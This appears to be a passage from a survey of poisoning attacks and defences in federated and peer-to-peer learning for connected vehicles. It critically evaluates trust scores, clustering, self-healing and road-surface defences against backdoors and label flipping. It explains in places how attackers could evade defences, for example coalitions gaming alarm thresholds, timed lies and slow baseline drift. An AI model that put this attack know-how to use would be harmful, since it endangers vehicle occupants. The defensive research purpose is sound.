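Suppose a simplified model has two parameters, and the second is always twice the first in honest updates, such as (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). A compressor that keeps a single number can rebuild all of these exactly. Its closest reconstruction of (2, −4) is (−1.2, −2.4), which is a large error. The method can therefore detect an update that breaks a pattern even when each of its values looks normal. The same compressor would rebuild (10, 20) exactly, so an attacker who exaggerates a normal update might go undetected.

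RAFL weights each participant's model according to how similar it is to the average model. Several learning loops train personalised detectors, which should help when honest participants have different data.

In Yu and Suri's design for RAFL in *Machine Learning Frameworks for Autonomous System*, a server at the edge of the mobile network runs both detectors and combines the models, so detection isn't peer-to-peer. Yuksek and Yu (2023), in *Federated Meta Learning for UAV Visual Navigation in Urban Airspace*, describe a drone version as peer-to-peer, with the same detectors. If it is, each drone, or some group of drones, would have to do the server's job. A detector on one vehicle would have far fewer updates to learn from, most of them from the same few neighbours.

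Yu and colleagues report that RAFL was more accurate and efficient than other defences when participants' data differed. TAS-S compares RAFL with plain averaging under a sign-flipping attack, in which corrupted participants reverse the direction of their updates. This is a useful first test but an easy one, because reversed updates are conspicuous. *Federated meta learning for visual navigation in GPS-denied urban airspace* (Yuksek, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a drone study based on this work, left testing of attack detection to future work.

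### Trust, coalitions and self-healing

Bouhaddi and Adi designed their defence for peers from the start. Each vehicle keeps a reputation for every neighbour and uses the reputations as weights when it averages their models. In each round, it computes the median of the models it receives and measures d_j, the distance of neighbour j's model from that median. The neighbour's trust score for the round is

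$$s_j = \exp\left(-\frac{d_j}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var} + \varepsilon}}\right)$$

where Var is the variance of all these distances and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A distance that would look suspicious among very similar neighbours costs less trust when neighbours vary widely, which is what makes the score self-tuning.

In the earlier example, a vehicle with the value 1.0 receives 0.9 and 1.1 from ordinary cars, 3.0 from a car that has driven in snow, and 10 from a malicious car. The table compares the trust scores with and without the malicious car.

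| Neighbour's value | Trust score with the liar present | Trust score without the liar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 3.0 (snow car) | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 10 (liar) | 0.07 | – |

The vehicle correctly gives the liar a low score, but the snow car scores well only because the liar's value makes its own look normal by comparison. Two corrupted vehicles could exploit this by having one send an absurd value so that the other's moderately bad value seems trustworthy.

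Each neighbour starts with a reputation of 1, and each new reputation is 70% of the old one plus 30% of the latest score. If everyone kept sending the same values, the liar's reputation would fall to 0.39 after three rounds and just under 0.10 after ten. Assuming the vehicle gives itself a reputation of 1, its average would settle at about 1.65, much closer to the honest mean of 1.5 than the plain average of 3.2.

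The formula has a weakness that clipping avoids. A single corrupted neighbour increases the variance as its value becomes more extreme, so its trust score stops falling. With four neighbours, the score levels off at about 0.10. The corrupted neighbour's share of the average is then about 2.4%, so a value of 1,000 would raise the vehicle's value by about 24. One corrupted neighbour can still move the average by any amount, because the published procedure neither drops neighbours nor limits the size of their updates.

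Honest neighbours can also lose trust when their distances from the median are similar. If three neighbours are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 away, the distances have a standard deviation of only 0.08, and all three trust scores are below 0.0001. None of the three stands out, but the vehicle would nearly ignore them all.

Bouhaddi and Adi were mainly concerned with coalitions of corrupted neighbours, whose similar updates keep the variance low and their reputations high. The vehicle therefore raises an alarm when three conditions hold together:

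- the variance is below 0.001
- more than 60% of its neighbours have reputations of at least 0.8
- its own loss is above 0.5

If a vehicle's trusted neighbours all agree but the vehicle still does badly on its own data, the neighbours may be misleading it.

The alarm starts a self-healing phase of ten rounds. In each round, the vehicle gives 95% of the weight to its own model and 5% to its neighbours' combined models. If its loss has fallen by the end of the phase, it gradually restores the neighbours' weight; otherwise it continues healing. If every neighbour kept sending the same bad value and local training did not counteract it, ten rounds would move the vehicle's model up to 40% of the way to that value.

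These conditions can also hold when no car is malicious. Suppose a car that has never driven in snow arrives in a mountain town where the local cars have nearly identical winter models. The newcomer's loss is high because it hasn't learned to drive there yet. If the local cars have earned good reputations, the newcomer will isolate itself from the neighbours that could help it. A backdoor, by contrast, keeps the loss low, so it never triggers the alarm.

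The experiments tested peer-to-peer learning on handwritten digit recognition rather than a vehicle task. Fifty participants trained for 200 rounds, each receiving information from about four others. Each had 1,200 images, with a different mix of digits. The researchers tracked one target participant and compared the full defence with no defence, fixed weights, and trust scores alone.

With one corrupted neighbour, trust scores alone detected over 65% of malicious updates. The detection rate fell to 42% when 40% of the neighbours formed a coalition, and to 18% when all of them did. The full defence detected more than 90% in every scenario, including one in which attackers came and went during training. It also gave the target the lowest loss throughout.

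The drop from 65% to 18% is good evidence that trust based on agreement fails against coalitions. The 90% figure is harder to interpret because the alarm concerns a whole neighbourhood and doesn't identify individual liars, and Bouhaddi and Adi do not explain how they counted a detected neighbour. A coalition of 40% can't reach the 60% condition by itself, so the alarm depends on the target trusting some honest neighbours as well. When every neighbour is corrupted, the target can do no better than learn alone, so the comparison should have included a participant that trained alone.

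The thresholds are also fixed constants, so a coalition that knew the 0.001 limit could avoid the alarm by making its updates slightly less alike. Bouhaddi and Adi leave thresholds that adjust to context for future work.

### Clusters and probability distributions

In *Byzantine-robust Decentralized Federated Learning via Dual-domain Clustering and Trust Bootstrapping*, Sun, Liu and colleagues present DFL-Dual, a peer-to-peer defence designed for cases where corrupted neighbours outnumber honest ones and honest data differ greatly. They argue that the distance between two models is a poor guide when the models have very many parameters, so DFL-Dual also estimates how different the neighbours' data are.

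A vehicle can't see a neighbour's data, so it creates a substitute. It starts with artificial pictures and random labels, then adjusts the pictures until training on them would change the model in roughly the way the neighbour's training did. Sun and colleagues adapted this method from a privacy attack that recovers training pictures from gradients. In their version, the artificial pictures should resemble the neighbour's data as a whole without revealing any private picture.

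The vehicle then compares every pair of artificial datasets using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one set of values would have to move to match another. It combines this with the distance between the two models. It uses these combined distances to calculate how far each neighbour diverges from the rest, and divides the neighbourhood into two groups by that measure. Finally, it averages the models in whichever group is more similar to its own, so attackers don't prevail just by being the majority.

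The method keeps one group and discards the other, so it will normally exclude at least one neighbour even when all are honest. An unusual vehicle may also end up in a group by itself. That group would match the vehicle's model perfectly, because it contains no other model, so the vehicle would learn from nobody.

DFL-Dual also reduces privacy. To make the artificial pictures, a vehicle needs to know how much each neighbour's model changed during local training, which peers could otherwise keep secret, as Sharma and colleagues describe. The method isn't fully self-tuning, because someone still has to choose two upper limits and the relative weight of the two distances.

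Sun and colleagues tested DFL-Dual on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small photographs. They report that it clearly outperformed existing defences against attacks that included backdoors and attempts to reduce overall accuracy. None of the tasks involved a vehicle, and making artificial data for every neighbour in every round would put a considerable load on a car's computer.

A Bayesian defence works with probability distributions, so each participant sends a best estimate of every parameter and a variance that expresses its uncertainty. The usual way to combine estimates is to weight each by 1 divided by its variance, which gives confident participants more influence. A corrupted vehicle can exploit this by reporting a falsely low variance. If an honest vehicle reports 1 with a variance of 1, and a corrupted one reports 10 with a variance of 0.01, the combined estimate is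 about 9.9. SABRE, a defence for Bayesian peer-to-peer learning, replaces this way of combining estimates. Its designers report that it doesn't need an honest majority, but they too tested it on image classification and not on vehicles.

### Learning the settings of a defence

Almost every defence has settings that someone must choose, and the best choice depends on whether an attack is under way. Regularisation, a standard technique that penalises large parameter values, is a simple example. Suppose a model has one parameter x and the training data are ten numbers a_k. Regularised training minimises

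$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k}(x - a_k)^2 + \lambda x^2$$

and the answer is the mean of the data divided by 1 + λ.

If all ten numbers are 1, the best setting is λ = 0, and the model learns 1. If an attacker changes one of them to 31, the mean becomes 4. The model then learns 4 with λ = 0, but 1 with λ = 3. If the fleet keeps λ = 3 when nobody is attacking, the model learns 0.25. Researchers at Imperial College London, studying regularisation under data poisoning, also found that a fixed setting either protected too little or reduced accuracy when there was no attack. Their work concerned ordinary training in one place, with no peers or vehicles.

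Alternatively, a vehicle could learn the setting by trying several values of λ and keeping the one that works best on a few examples it trusts. Here, it would choose 0 when there is no attack and 3 under attack. The trusted examples then become the weak point, because they have to be clean and include the conditions the vehicle will meet. If they cover only dry roads, the vehicle will choose a setting that suits dry roads and suppresses what other cars have learned about snow.

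*Meta Stackelberg Game* (2024) goes further and trains a whole defence before real training begins. A simulated attacker uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to find strong attacks, and the defender learns a strategy that works against many of them and can be adjusted quickly to what it observes later. The name comes from a type of game in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. The defence is for federated learning with a server. In experiments, it performed strongly against model poisoning and backdoors, including types of attack that the defender didn't know.

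The training also provably reaches an approximate balance between attacker and defender. For an error of ε, the number of training steps grows in proportion to 1/ε², and each step needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving the error would take about 64 times as many samples in total. This result concerns how the defence learns and doesn't guarantee safety against attacks that the simulation left out. Using the idea between vehicles would also require simulating changing neighbours and attackers that send different models to different cars.

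### Models in pieces and models with noise

Changing how peers communicate can weaken an otherwise effective defence. For example, peers may send a model in pieces to save bandwidth or protect privacy. A thesis at Delft University of Technology reports unfavourable results in this setting for adaptive norm clipping, which adjusts the maximum length of an update, and for Sentinel, which screens neighbours' models partly by testing them on the vehicle's own data.

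Sharing models in pieces makes the clipping threshold harder to set, because a vehicle with ten neighbours might receive only two copies of a given piece. If one is corrupted, half of the evidence for setting the threshold comes from the attacker. Testing on local data is also harder, because the vehicle can't run one piece of a model on its own. It can fill in the missing parts from its own model, but if the piece is a hundredth of the whole, the combination will usually perform much like the vehicle's own model and pass the test, even if the piece is corrupted.

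A second Delft thesis found that protecting privacy with noise conflicts with detecting attackers. Each participant adds random noise to its model before sending it, so that neighbours can't work out details of its training data. The noise also hides the differences that a defence uses to detect attackers.

Suppose a model has a million parameters and honest vehicles add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each. The noise moves the model by about 10, since √1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10. An honest model that was 1 away from the receiver's is then about 10.05 away. A corrupted vehicle has no reason to add noise, and it can send a model that is 10 away in a direction of its choice without the distance looking unusual to the receiver. Without the honest vehicles' noise, the corrupted model would have been ten times as far away as the honest one.

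Averaging removes much of the noise in honest updates, because the noise points in random directions, but it doesn't remove a deliberate shift. A defence that adapts its threshold to the observed distances will loosen the threshold in response to the noise and accept the attacker's update. Stronger privacy makes this worse because it requires more noise.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test includes an attacker who knows the defence. Fang and colleagues tested BALANCE this way, and Gaucher and colleagues' attackers searched for the most harmful distortion for each victim. Sun and colleagues tested adaptive attacks by giving some attackers access to every honest participant's model. Bouhaddi and Adi varied the number of attackers and when they appeared, but their results don't include an attacker who shaped updates around the alarm's thresholds.

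Researchers must also test a defence on some attacks that weren't used to tune it. If a designer adjusts thresholds until the defence defeats five attacks, its success against those five is weak evidence that it would stop a sixth. Ordinary machine learning has the same problem, and researchers there test a model on examples they kept out of its training. Syros and colleagues found the clipping limits that stopped the backdoor in their experiments by trial and error, so a fair follow-up would keep the limits and change the attack. *Meta Stackelberg Game* comes closest to this standard by testing against types of attack that the defender didn't know.

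Evaluating a defence requires counting the honest vehicles it excludes as well as the corrupted ones it catches. If 2% of 1,000 neighbouring vehicles are corrupted, a defence that catches 90% of them but also excludes 10% of the honest ones would exclude 18 corrupted vehicles and 98 honest ones. About 84% of the excluded vehicles would be honest.

The average rate of wrongful exclusion can also be misleading. If 1% of honest cars have driven in snow and the defence always excludes them but no other honest cars, the average is only 1%, but the fleet learns nothing about snow. Researchers should therefore report the rate separately for honest vehicles with unusual data. Bouhaddi and Adi report only the detection of malicious neighbours. Sun and colleagues measure accuracy and attack success, but not how many honest neighbours the method drops.

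Fleet operators also need to know how much a defence degrades learning when nobody attacks, which will be most of the time. BALANCE matched plain averaging in this case. Sun and colleagues also compared DFL-Dual with ordinary peer-to-peer learning without attackers, on the digit and clothing datasets. All four of Bouhaddi and Adi's scenarios contain attackers, so the results don't show how often honest agreement triggers the self-healing phase. A useful comparison would also include vehicles that train alone, to check that sharing under the defence is no worse than not sharing.

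Finally, an evaluation has to report the accuracy of the worst-off vehicle, because the average can hide it. If 49 vehicles recognise 95% of signs and one recognises 20%, the average is still 93.5%. Fang and colleagues reported results for the worst honest participant, as did Bhowmick and Koutsoukos. Bouhaddi and Adi followed a single target, which shows what an attack does to one victim but not whether it harms other vehicles more.

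By these standards, BALANCE is the most thoroughly tested of the peer-to-peer defences described so far, but Gabrielli and Tolomei found that it did much worse when they moved the attackers and loosened its settings. There is less evidence for the newer combinations of signals, even where their reported detection rates are higher.

### Shifting the baseline slowly

A defence that learns what is normal from incoming updates can learn the wrong thing if they change slowly enough. Suppose a vehicle keeps a baseline for some parameter and accepts any value within 1.0 of it. After each round, the baseline moves 10% of the way to the average of the accepted values. Four honest neighbours send 1, and a corrupted fifth neighbour always sends the largest value the vehicle will accept.

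If the honest vehicles' own data support a value of 1, they keep sending 1 and the baseline stops rising at 1.25. But if their data contain little information about this parameter, they may follow the shared model instead. In the extreme case, they send the current baseline, which then rises by 0.02 every round without limit. After 500 rounds it has gone from 1 to 11, and the corrupted vehicle has never sent a value that the defence classifies as abnormal.

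Slow steering should therefore work best on conditions a fleet rarely encounters, such as black ice, because few cars would correct a drift in how the model handles them. Thousands of cars pass ordinary stop signs every day and would correct a drift in how the model recognises them.

RAFL's autoencoder has a moving baseline of this kind because it keeps training as updates arrive. An attacker who changed its updates gradually might train the autoencoder to reconstruct them well. Only an experiment could show whether this works in practice, since it depends on how quickly the autoencoder learns and how many honest updates it sees.

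Reputation systems are also vulnerable to a neighbour that lies only occasionally. Under Bouhaddi and Adi's rule, a neighbour that lied in one round out of five, scoring 0 in that round and 1 in the others, would have a reputation of about 0.91 each time it lied, so its lies would carry nearly full weight. Their scenario with attackers that come and go is similar, but it does not test a neighbour that times its lies to let its reputation recover.

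Two earlier results suggest that an attacker could gradually manipulate the tuning of a defence, though neither tested this directly. Raynal and colleagues loosened ClippedGossip's theoretical threshold by driving honest models apart, but their attack was fast. On the activity task, Bhowmick and Koutsoukos tested an attack that built up slowly, but it targeted the model rather than the defence's tuning. A proper test would have an attacker spend many rounds shifting the baseline before trying to do any damage.

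The obvious way to protect against a slow attack is to use a fixed reference, such as a set of trusted examples or a copy of last month's baseline. In the example above, a vehicle that also compared updates with the original baseline would notice that 11 is far from 1. But when winter comes and the honest value jumps from 1 to 3, the vehicle will reject it whether it uses the current or the original baseline. A slow attack and a real change of season can produce the same updates, so the vehicle needs other evidence that the road is icy, such as its own wheels slipping.

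## Simulated driving: corrupted perception, prediction and warnings

Some errors in a driving model are far more dangerous than others. A car may crash if it mistakes ice for a dry road, whereas the opposite mistake only makes it slow down unnecessarily. Tests on handwritten digits can't capture this difference. Researchers have therefore corrupted models that classify messages from other vehicles, judge road surfaces from photographs, and predict a car's path. Only the message experiments were peer-to-peer, and none of this work involved a moving car.

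### Warnings about malicious messages

In the peer-to-peer study by Demir and colleagues, safety messages report a vehicle's position, speed and acceleration. Malicious messages flood the network, so the vehicles share a model that detects intrusions. Poisoning this model makes a later flood harder to detect.

The data came from a simulated morning rush hour with 64,779 messages. Of the 100 vehicles, 94 had data, each with 86 to 2,514 training messages. Links between vehicles changed as they moved. Besides the label reversal described earlier, the researchers tested flipping only some labels, jamming the exchange of models, and combining label flipping with jamming. They jammed the vehicles that performed best with sharing and poisoned those that learned best alone.

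| Attack | Average accuracy | Worst vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50 vehicles jammed | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| All vehicles jammed | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Half the labels flipped at random on 47 vehicles | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| All labels reversed on 47 vehicles | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| All labels reversed on 70 vehicles | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| All labels reversed on 47 vehicles, and 47 jammed | 0.47 | 0.24 |

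Jamming can only take away the benefit of sharing. When every vehicle was cut off, accuracy fell to the level vehicles reach alone. Poisoning can push accuracy below that level because vehicles then learn false information.

Reversing labels consistently did much more damage than corrupting them at random. Flipping half of the labels at random leaves no information in them. Yet when 70 of the 94 vehicles trained on such labels, average accuracy was still 0.72, higher than vehicles with clean data achieved alone. Reversing every label on 70 vehicles reduced average accuracy to 0.53. Random errors partly cancel when vehicles average their models, while consistent errors reinforce each other. A fleet may therefore tolerate many careless labelling errors and still be vulnerable to deliberate ones.

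Jamming doesn't always make poisoning worse. With all labels reversed on 70 vehicles, jamming 47 raised average accuracy from 0.53 to 0.56. The researchers say this happened because jamming stopped some misleading models from spreading. The difference may also be due to chance, since they give a single figure for each setting and no measure of variation between runs.

An attacker might be able to choose good targets without inside knowledge, by listening to radio traffic to find the vehicles that spend their time in the largest connected groups. When the researchers reversed all labels on 47 of these vehicles, average accuracy fell to 0.61, compared with 0.66 when they poisoned the 47 best learners instead. With 70 vehicles, the two ways of choosing targets gave similar results.

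### Teaching the detector to miss attacks

*Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) used the same simulated traffic to study attacks with a narrower aim. The attacker relabels malicious messages as benign and leaves the benign labels unchanged, so that the detector learns to let malicious messages through.

In a vehicle that learned alone, the detector missed 23% of malicious messages before the attack and 54% when the attacker relabelled half of the malicious training messages. When the attacker relabelled all of them, it missed every malicious message, because it had no examples of them left to learn from. Meanwhile, false alarms fell from 17% to 5% and then to zero, so anyone who judged the detector only by its false alarms would have thought it was improving.

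The researchers then let the vehicles share models. They chose some vehicles from the largest connected groups and relabelled all the malicious messages on them. The detectors missed 56% of malicious messages with 25 poisoned vehicles, 70% with 47, and 84% with 70.

The researchers also tested a backdoor, using a particular reported position as the trigger. When a vehicle learned alone, altering 10% of its training messages made its detector accept 94% of malicious messages that contained the trigger. The detector missed 26% of malicious messages without the trigger, about the same as before the attack. When vehicles shared models, poisoning 10 of them gave the backdoor an average success rate of just over 20%, and poisoning 70 raised it to 90%.

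### Does sharing protect the fleet?

Demir and colleagues conclude that sharing makes learning more resilient, because an attacker has to poison many vehicles to fool the network as thoroughly as it can fool one vehicle that learns alone. But they compare a single poisoned vehicle with the average of a network that also contains clean ones. It would be fairer to compare two whole fleets, one that shares and one that doesn't.

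Suppose all 94 vehicles learn alone and the attacker relabels every malicious message on 25 of them. Those 25 miss everything. If each of the other 69 misses 23%, as the vehicle in the experiment did before the attack, the fleet's average is

(25 × 100% + 69 × 23%) / 94 ≈ 43%

which is lower than the 56% measured with sharing. Most vehicles probably do worse alone than the one in the experiment, but even if the other 69 missed a third of malicious messages, the average would be only 51%. The backdoor gives a similar result. If 10 vehicles learning alone were fooled 94% of the time and the rest almost never, the average would be about 11%, compared with just over 20% with sharing.

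This rough calculation suggests that sharing helps poisoned vehicles, which receive good models from their neighbours, and harms clean vehicles, which receive bad ones. The researchers would need to report results for poisoned and clean vehicles separately to measure the two effects. The experiments also don't include a version with a server, so they provide no evidence about whether removing the server makes a fleet safer.

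### Cleaning the data before training

The defences in this study leave the averaging step alone. Each vehicle instead screens its own training messages before it learns from them.

A vehicle can counter relabelling by summarising each message as two numbers and finding the centre of the malicious messages and the centre of the benign ones. It then removes any message labelled benign that lies closer to the malicious centre. This method caught 78% of the altered messages but also flagged 27% of the genuinely benign ones. The sample had 1,582 messages, of which 443 were altered. If all the others were benign, the method would flag about 346 altered messages and 308 benign ones, so almost half of the messages it removed would be benign.

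Demir and colleagues report that this screening improved the detection of malicious messages across the network by 23% on average. However, the version they used located the two centres using the pre-attack labels, which a real vehicle wouldn't have.

The defence against backdoors bases its cutoff on the reported positions. The vehicle finds their median, measures how far each position is from it, and takes the median of those distances. Suppose five messages report positions of 100, 110, 120, 130 and 500 metres along a road. The median is 120, the distances are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 380, and their median is 10. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives about 15, an estimate of the standard deviation that a single extreme value can't inflate. The vehicle discards any position more than twice this estimate, or about 30 metres, from the median, so it drops the message reporting 500 metres.

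If traffic were more spread out, the threshold would be wider. But the vehicle would also drop an honest message from 160 metres. The researchers report an average improvement of 38%, and checking the entire dataset took about half a second. They applied the test only to the position values, where they had placed the trigger. They didn't try a trigger in another part of the message or one close to the usual positions.

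As with the adaptive learning rates of Wu and colleagues, a hacked vehicle can simply skip this step.

### When standing water looks like dry road

A camera can recognise water or ice on the road early enough for the car to slow down. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Safeguarding Federated Learning-based Road Condition Classification*, studied attacks in which some vehicles relabel dangerous surfaces as safe. They used photographs from vehicle-mounted cameras and simulated 40 vehicles. A trusted server picked 8 of them in each round. Twelve of the 40 were malicious and, in one task, relabelled standing water as dry road.

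Without a defence, overall accuracy on that task fell by less than 4 percentage points, averaged over three kinds of neural network, but the share of water images that the model recognised fell by almost 24 points. The study's figures for how often the model mistook water for dry road are harder to interpret. One network recognised 58% of water images and supposedly mistook 49% for dry road, a total of more than 100%.

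Liu and Papadimitratos (2026), in *FedTrident*, give a clearer example of how an average can hide a dangerous error. A server trained a model to distinguish 27 kinds of road surface, using 100 simulated vehicles. Thirty of them relabelled wet mud as smooth, dry asphalt. For one of the networks, with no defence, the results were:

| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 60.6% | 59.5% |
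| Wet mud recognised | 73.2% | 42.0% |
| Wet mud mistaken for smooth, dry asphalt | 0.2% | 30.2% |

The test set had 16,200 images, and the percentages are consistent with 600 images of each surface. The model therefore recognised 439 images of wet mud before the attack and 252 after it. This loss of 187 images, or 1.15% of the test set, accounts for the entire fall in overall accuracy. The number of images misclassified as the attackers intended rose from 1 to 181.

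On real roads, a dangerous surface may be much rarer than one image in 27. If wet mud made up one image in 1,000, the same attack would lower overall accuracy by only about 0.03 points:

31.2 points × 1/1,000 ≈ 0.03 points

An engineer who looked only at the average would probably take this for ordinary variation between training runs.

The researchers also propose a safety score that gives extra weight to serious mistakes. They rank surfaces by danger, from dry road to ice, and weight each error by

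$$d = \left(\frac{e}{2}\right)^{k}$$

where e is about 2.718 and k is the number of places between the true surface and the predicted one. A mistake of one place counts 1.36 times as much as a correct answer, and a mistake of five places, such as ice for dry road, counts 4.64 times as much. The score is the number of correct answers divided by the total weight of all answers.

In the wet mud experiment, this score fell only from 27.0% to 25.8%. It accounts for how serious an error is, but it averages over all images, so a rare error has little effect. It also penalises mistaking dry road for ice as heavily as mistaking ice for dry road. Reporting each dangerous mistake separately, as in the last row of the table, is a more direct check.

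### Catching vehicles that relabel their data

General defences did poorly in these experiments, partly because a vehicle that relabels its data otherwise trains normally, so most of its model looks like an honest vehicle's.

FLARE, the defence from the 2025 study, uses only the network's final layer, which has one output for each road surface. Vehicles that relabel water as dry road push the outputs for those two surfaces in a different direction than honest vehicles do. The server finds the two outputs that changed most across all the updates it received, groups the updates by their changes to those outputs, and drops the outliers. It bans vehicles that it has flagged too many times.

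FLARE was usually among the best defences tested, but Liu and Papadimitratos acknowledge that a large gap remained between its results and those without an attack. Without an attack, the models recognised roughly 70% to 80% of the images that the attackers later targeted. When the models were attacked with FLARE defending them, they recognised 48% to 74%.

FedTrident, its successor, also considers the direction in which the outputs change and gives each vehicle a rating. A vehicle starts at 0.80 and gains 0.05 each time its update looks good. It loses 0.15 the first time its update looks bad, 0.30 the second time in a row and 0.45 the third, so three bad results in a row are enough for a permanent ban. The server then subtracts the banned vehicle's past contributions from the shared model.

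In one set of tests, the model recognised 61% of water images when the server only filtered updates, 75% when it also banned vehicles, and 88% when it also removed the banned vehicles' past contributions. Across six networks and three tasks, with 30% of vehicles malicious, models trained with FedTrident recognised an average of 81% of the targeted images, compared with 76% for models trained without an attack or a defence.

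FedTrident's server can also reject a new shared model if it does worse on the surface that seems to be under attack. This may explain why the defended model beat the unattacked one on that surface. It may also have made the defended model worse on other surfaces, as its overall accuracy was slightly lower, at 79% compared with 80%.

A more serious concern is that FedTrident always divides the updates into two groups and discards the denser one, even when nobody attacks. With 30 malicious vehicles among 100, and 20 taking part in each round, nearly every round contained some attackers to discard. Without attackers, the server would discard honest updates and could eventually ban vehicles that drive in similar places. FLARE's grouping method avoids this problem because it doesn't have to find two groups. Liu and Papadimitratos report no results for FedTrident without attackers.

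Like RAFL's detectors, both defences would be harder to run between peers, because a car is in contact with too few neighbours to form reliable groups. Ratings also require a car to recognise neighbours it has encountered before. It may be unable to do so, because vehicles use identity certificates that last only minutes or hours to prevent tracking.

### When the output is a path

FLARE and FedTrident both look for one class that attackers have turned into another. This doesn't work for models that predict distances or positions, because they have no classes. Their errors also have no upper limit, since a predicted position can be any distance from the correct one, while a classifier's error rate can't exceed 100%.

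Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a model to predict a car's path from a single camera image, as 17 points along the road ahead. They used about 80,000 images from 14 European countries and treated the route each car actually took as the correct answer. They simulated 40 vehicles, 4 of them malicious, and a server chose 10 at random in each of 30 rounds.

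In an attack called FLStealth, a malicious vehicle trains one model honestly, then trains a second to be as wrong as possible while staying close to the first, and sends the second. The table shows the average error under several defences, where lower is better.

| Defence | No attack | FLStealth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 342 billion |
| Trimmed mean | 3.2 | 3.3 million |
| FLTrust | 3.0 | 484 |
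| Multi-Krum | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Removing updates with a high error on the server's own images | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The huge numbers show that the attack made the model useless, but their exact size means little. Each is an average over ten runs, and one very bad run can dominate it.

Random selection may have contributed to the failure of the trimmed mean. The trimmed mean dropped the two highest and two lowest values, so three malicious vehicles pulling in the same direction could still influence the average. The server had about a 4% chance of picking at least three of the four malicious vehicles in any given round, and about a 72% chance of doing so at least once in 30 rounds.

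Testing updates on the server's own images worked against FLStealth because the attack has to increase the error to do any harm. It didn't help against a different attack that shuffled parts of the model: the error was 4.4 with or without the defence. Garg and colleagues got good results against all five attacks by running two error-based defences and keeping whichever result did better on the server's images.

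These tests were easier for the defences than a real fleet would be. The researchers gave the defences the correct number of malicious vehicles and distributed the images at random, so honest vehicles differed little from each other. Bhowmick and Koutsoukos proposed that a peer test its neighbours' models on its own images, but those images would cover only the roads the peer had driven.

### Backdoors that wait for a sign or a traffic pattern

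Garg and colleagues also planted a backdoor that bends the predicted path to the right when a red square appears in the image. They measured its effect by how much the average error rose when they added the square to test images. The increase was 0.33 with no defence, 0.39 with FLTrust and 0.06 with Multi-Krum. Two of the three error-based defences limited it to about 0.2. For the third, the paper lists an increase of 0.33, although the errors it gives with and without the square differ by 0.39.

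The paper draws conflicting conclusions from this. When presenting the results, it calls the two better error-based defences effective, but it later says that the backdoor evaded every defence. The second reading seems safer, because individual predictions showed the car still turning under Multi-Krum, despite the low figure.

The average error understates the danger here too, because the attack changes only the last 5 of the 17 points. If those five account for the whole increase of 0.33 without a defence, the error at each rises by about 1.1 on average. If the backdoor worked on only one image in ten, the error at each of those points would rise by about 11 in that image. The square could also raise the error by covering part of the road, and the researchers don't report how a clean model handles the same images. Counting how often the predicted path turns would be a better measure.

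A further test used a photograph of a realistic scene, in which a person stood by a road and held up a computer screen showing the pattern. The model predicted a right turn from this photograph, but a reasonable path when the person was edited out. The trigger can therefore work outside the edited test images, but one photograph isn't enough to establish how reliably.

*Don't Watch Me* (2022) describes a backdoor in a learned driving policy that is triggered by how nearby cars drive over a period of time, rather than by an object. It concerns a single vehicle's model, with no exchange between peers. In one simulated example, when the car two places ahead drives in a particular pattern, the backdoored car quickly crashes into the car directly in front of it. Other cars sometimes drive in a similar way without triggering the backdoor, because they aren't in the right position relative to the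 backdoored car.

A trigger like this would be hard to find by inspecting training data, since any single moment of it can look like ordinary traffic. Testing the finished model on normal journeys would also miss it unless other cars happened to reproduce it.

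## Simulated control, coordination and navigation

Researchers can test a road-surface classifier on a folder of photographs, because its output for one photograph doesn't change the next photograph. When a model controls a vehicle, its actions affect its later inputs. If it brakes late, the car ahead is closer at the next step, which makes the next decision harder. Engineers call a test closed-loop if it includes this feedback.

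Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward based on the results, and adjusts its policy to increase its total reward. A car might receive a reward for every step without a collision and a large penalty for a crash.

### Poisoned car-following

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a shared car-following policy while some participants sent corrupted updates. They built a highway simulator from traffic data that drones collected over Interstate 695 in Baltimore. In each scenario, a car controlled by the policy drives between two others that brake to a stop. The policy receives the two gaps and the speeds and accelerations of all three cars, then picks an acceleration between +3 and −12 m/s². The braking limit is higher than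 ordinary cars can reach on dry asphalt, which is about 8 to 10 m/s².

Ten participants trained the policy through a roadside server, so this was not peer-to-peer learning. The researchers tested it in more than 50,000 scenarios, leaving out those in which a crash was unavoidable. A policy trained by one participant alone avoided collisions 89% of the time, and the policy trained by all ten did so 100% of the time. The table shows the results when two of the ten were malicious.

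| Attack | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean | FLTrust | SecApp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random values | 14% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Designed against the median and trimmed mean | 15% | 7% | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| Kept as close to honest updates as they are to each other | 10% | 14% | 100% | 8% | 100% |

With plain averaging, the cars avoided collisions in only 8% to 15% of scenarios under each of the eight main attacks. They would have been much safer training alone. Every defence in the main comparison scored either 100% or less than 15%, probably because the leading car always brakes to a stop, so a policy that fails to respond crashes almost every time.

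In SecApp, the researchers' own defence, the server first keeps each gradient that is within a distance ψ of more than half of all the participants' gradients. It then picks the kept gradient nearest the mean of those kept as the centre. Finally, it accepts any gradient whose distance from the previous round's combined gradient is at most λ times the centre's distance from it, and averages the accepted ones. With λ = 10, if the previous combined gradient was 1.0 and the centre is now 1.2, the server accepts anything from −1.0 to 3.0. This range narrows when the centre is close to the previous combined gradient, so the defence is partly self-tuning.

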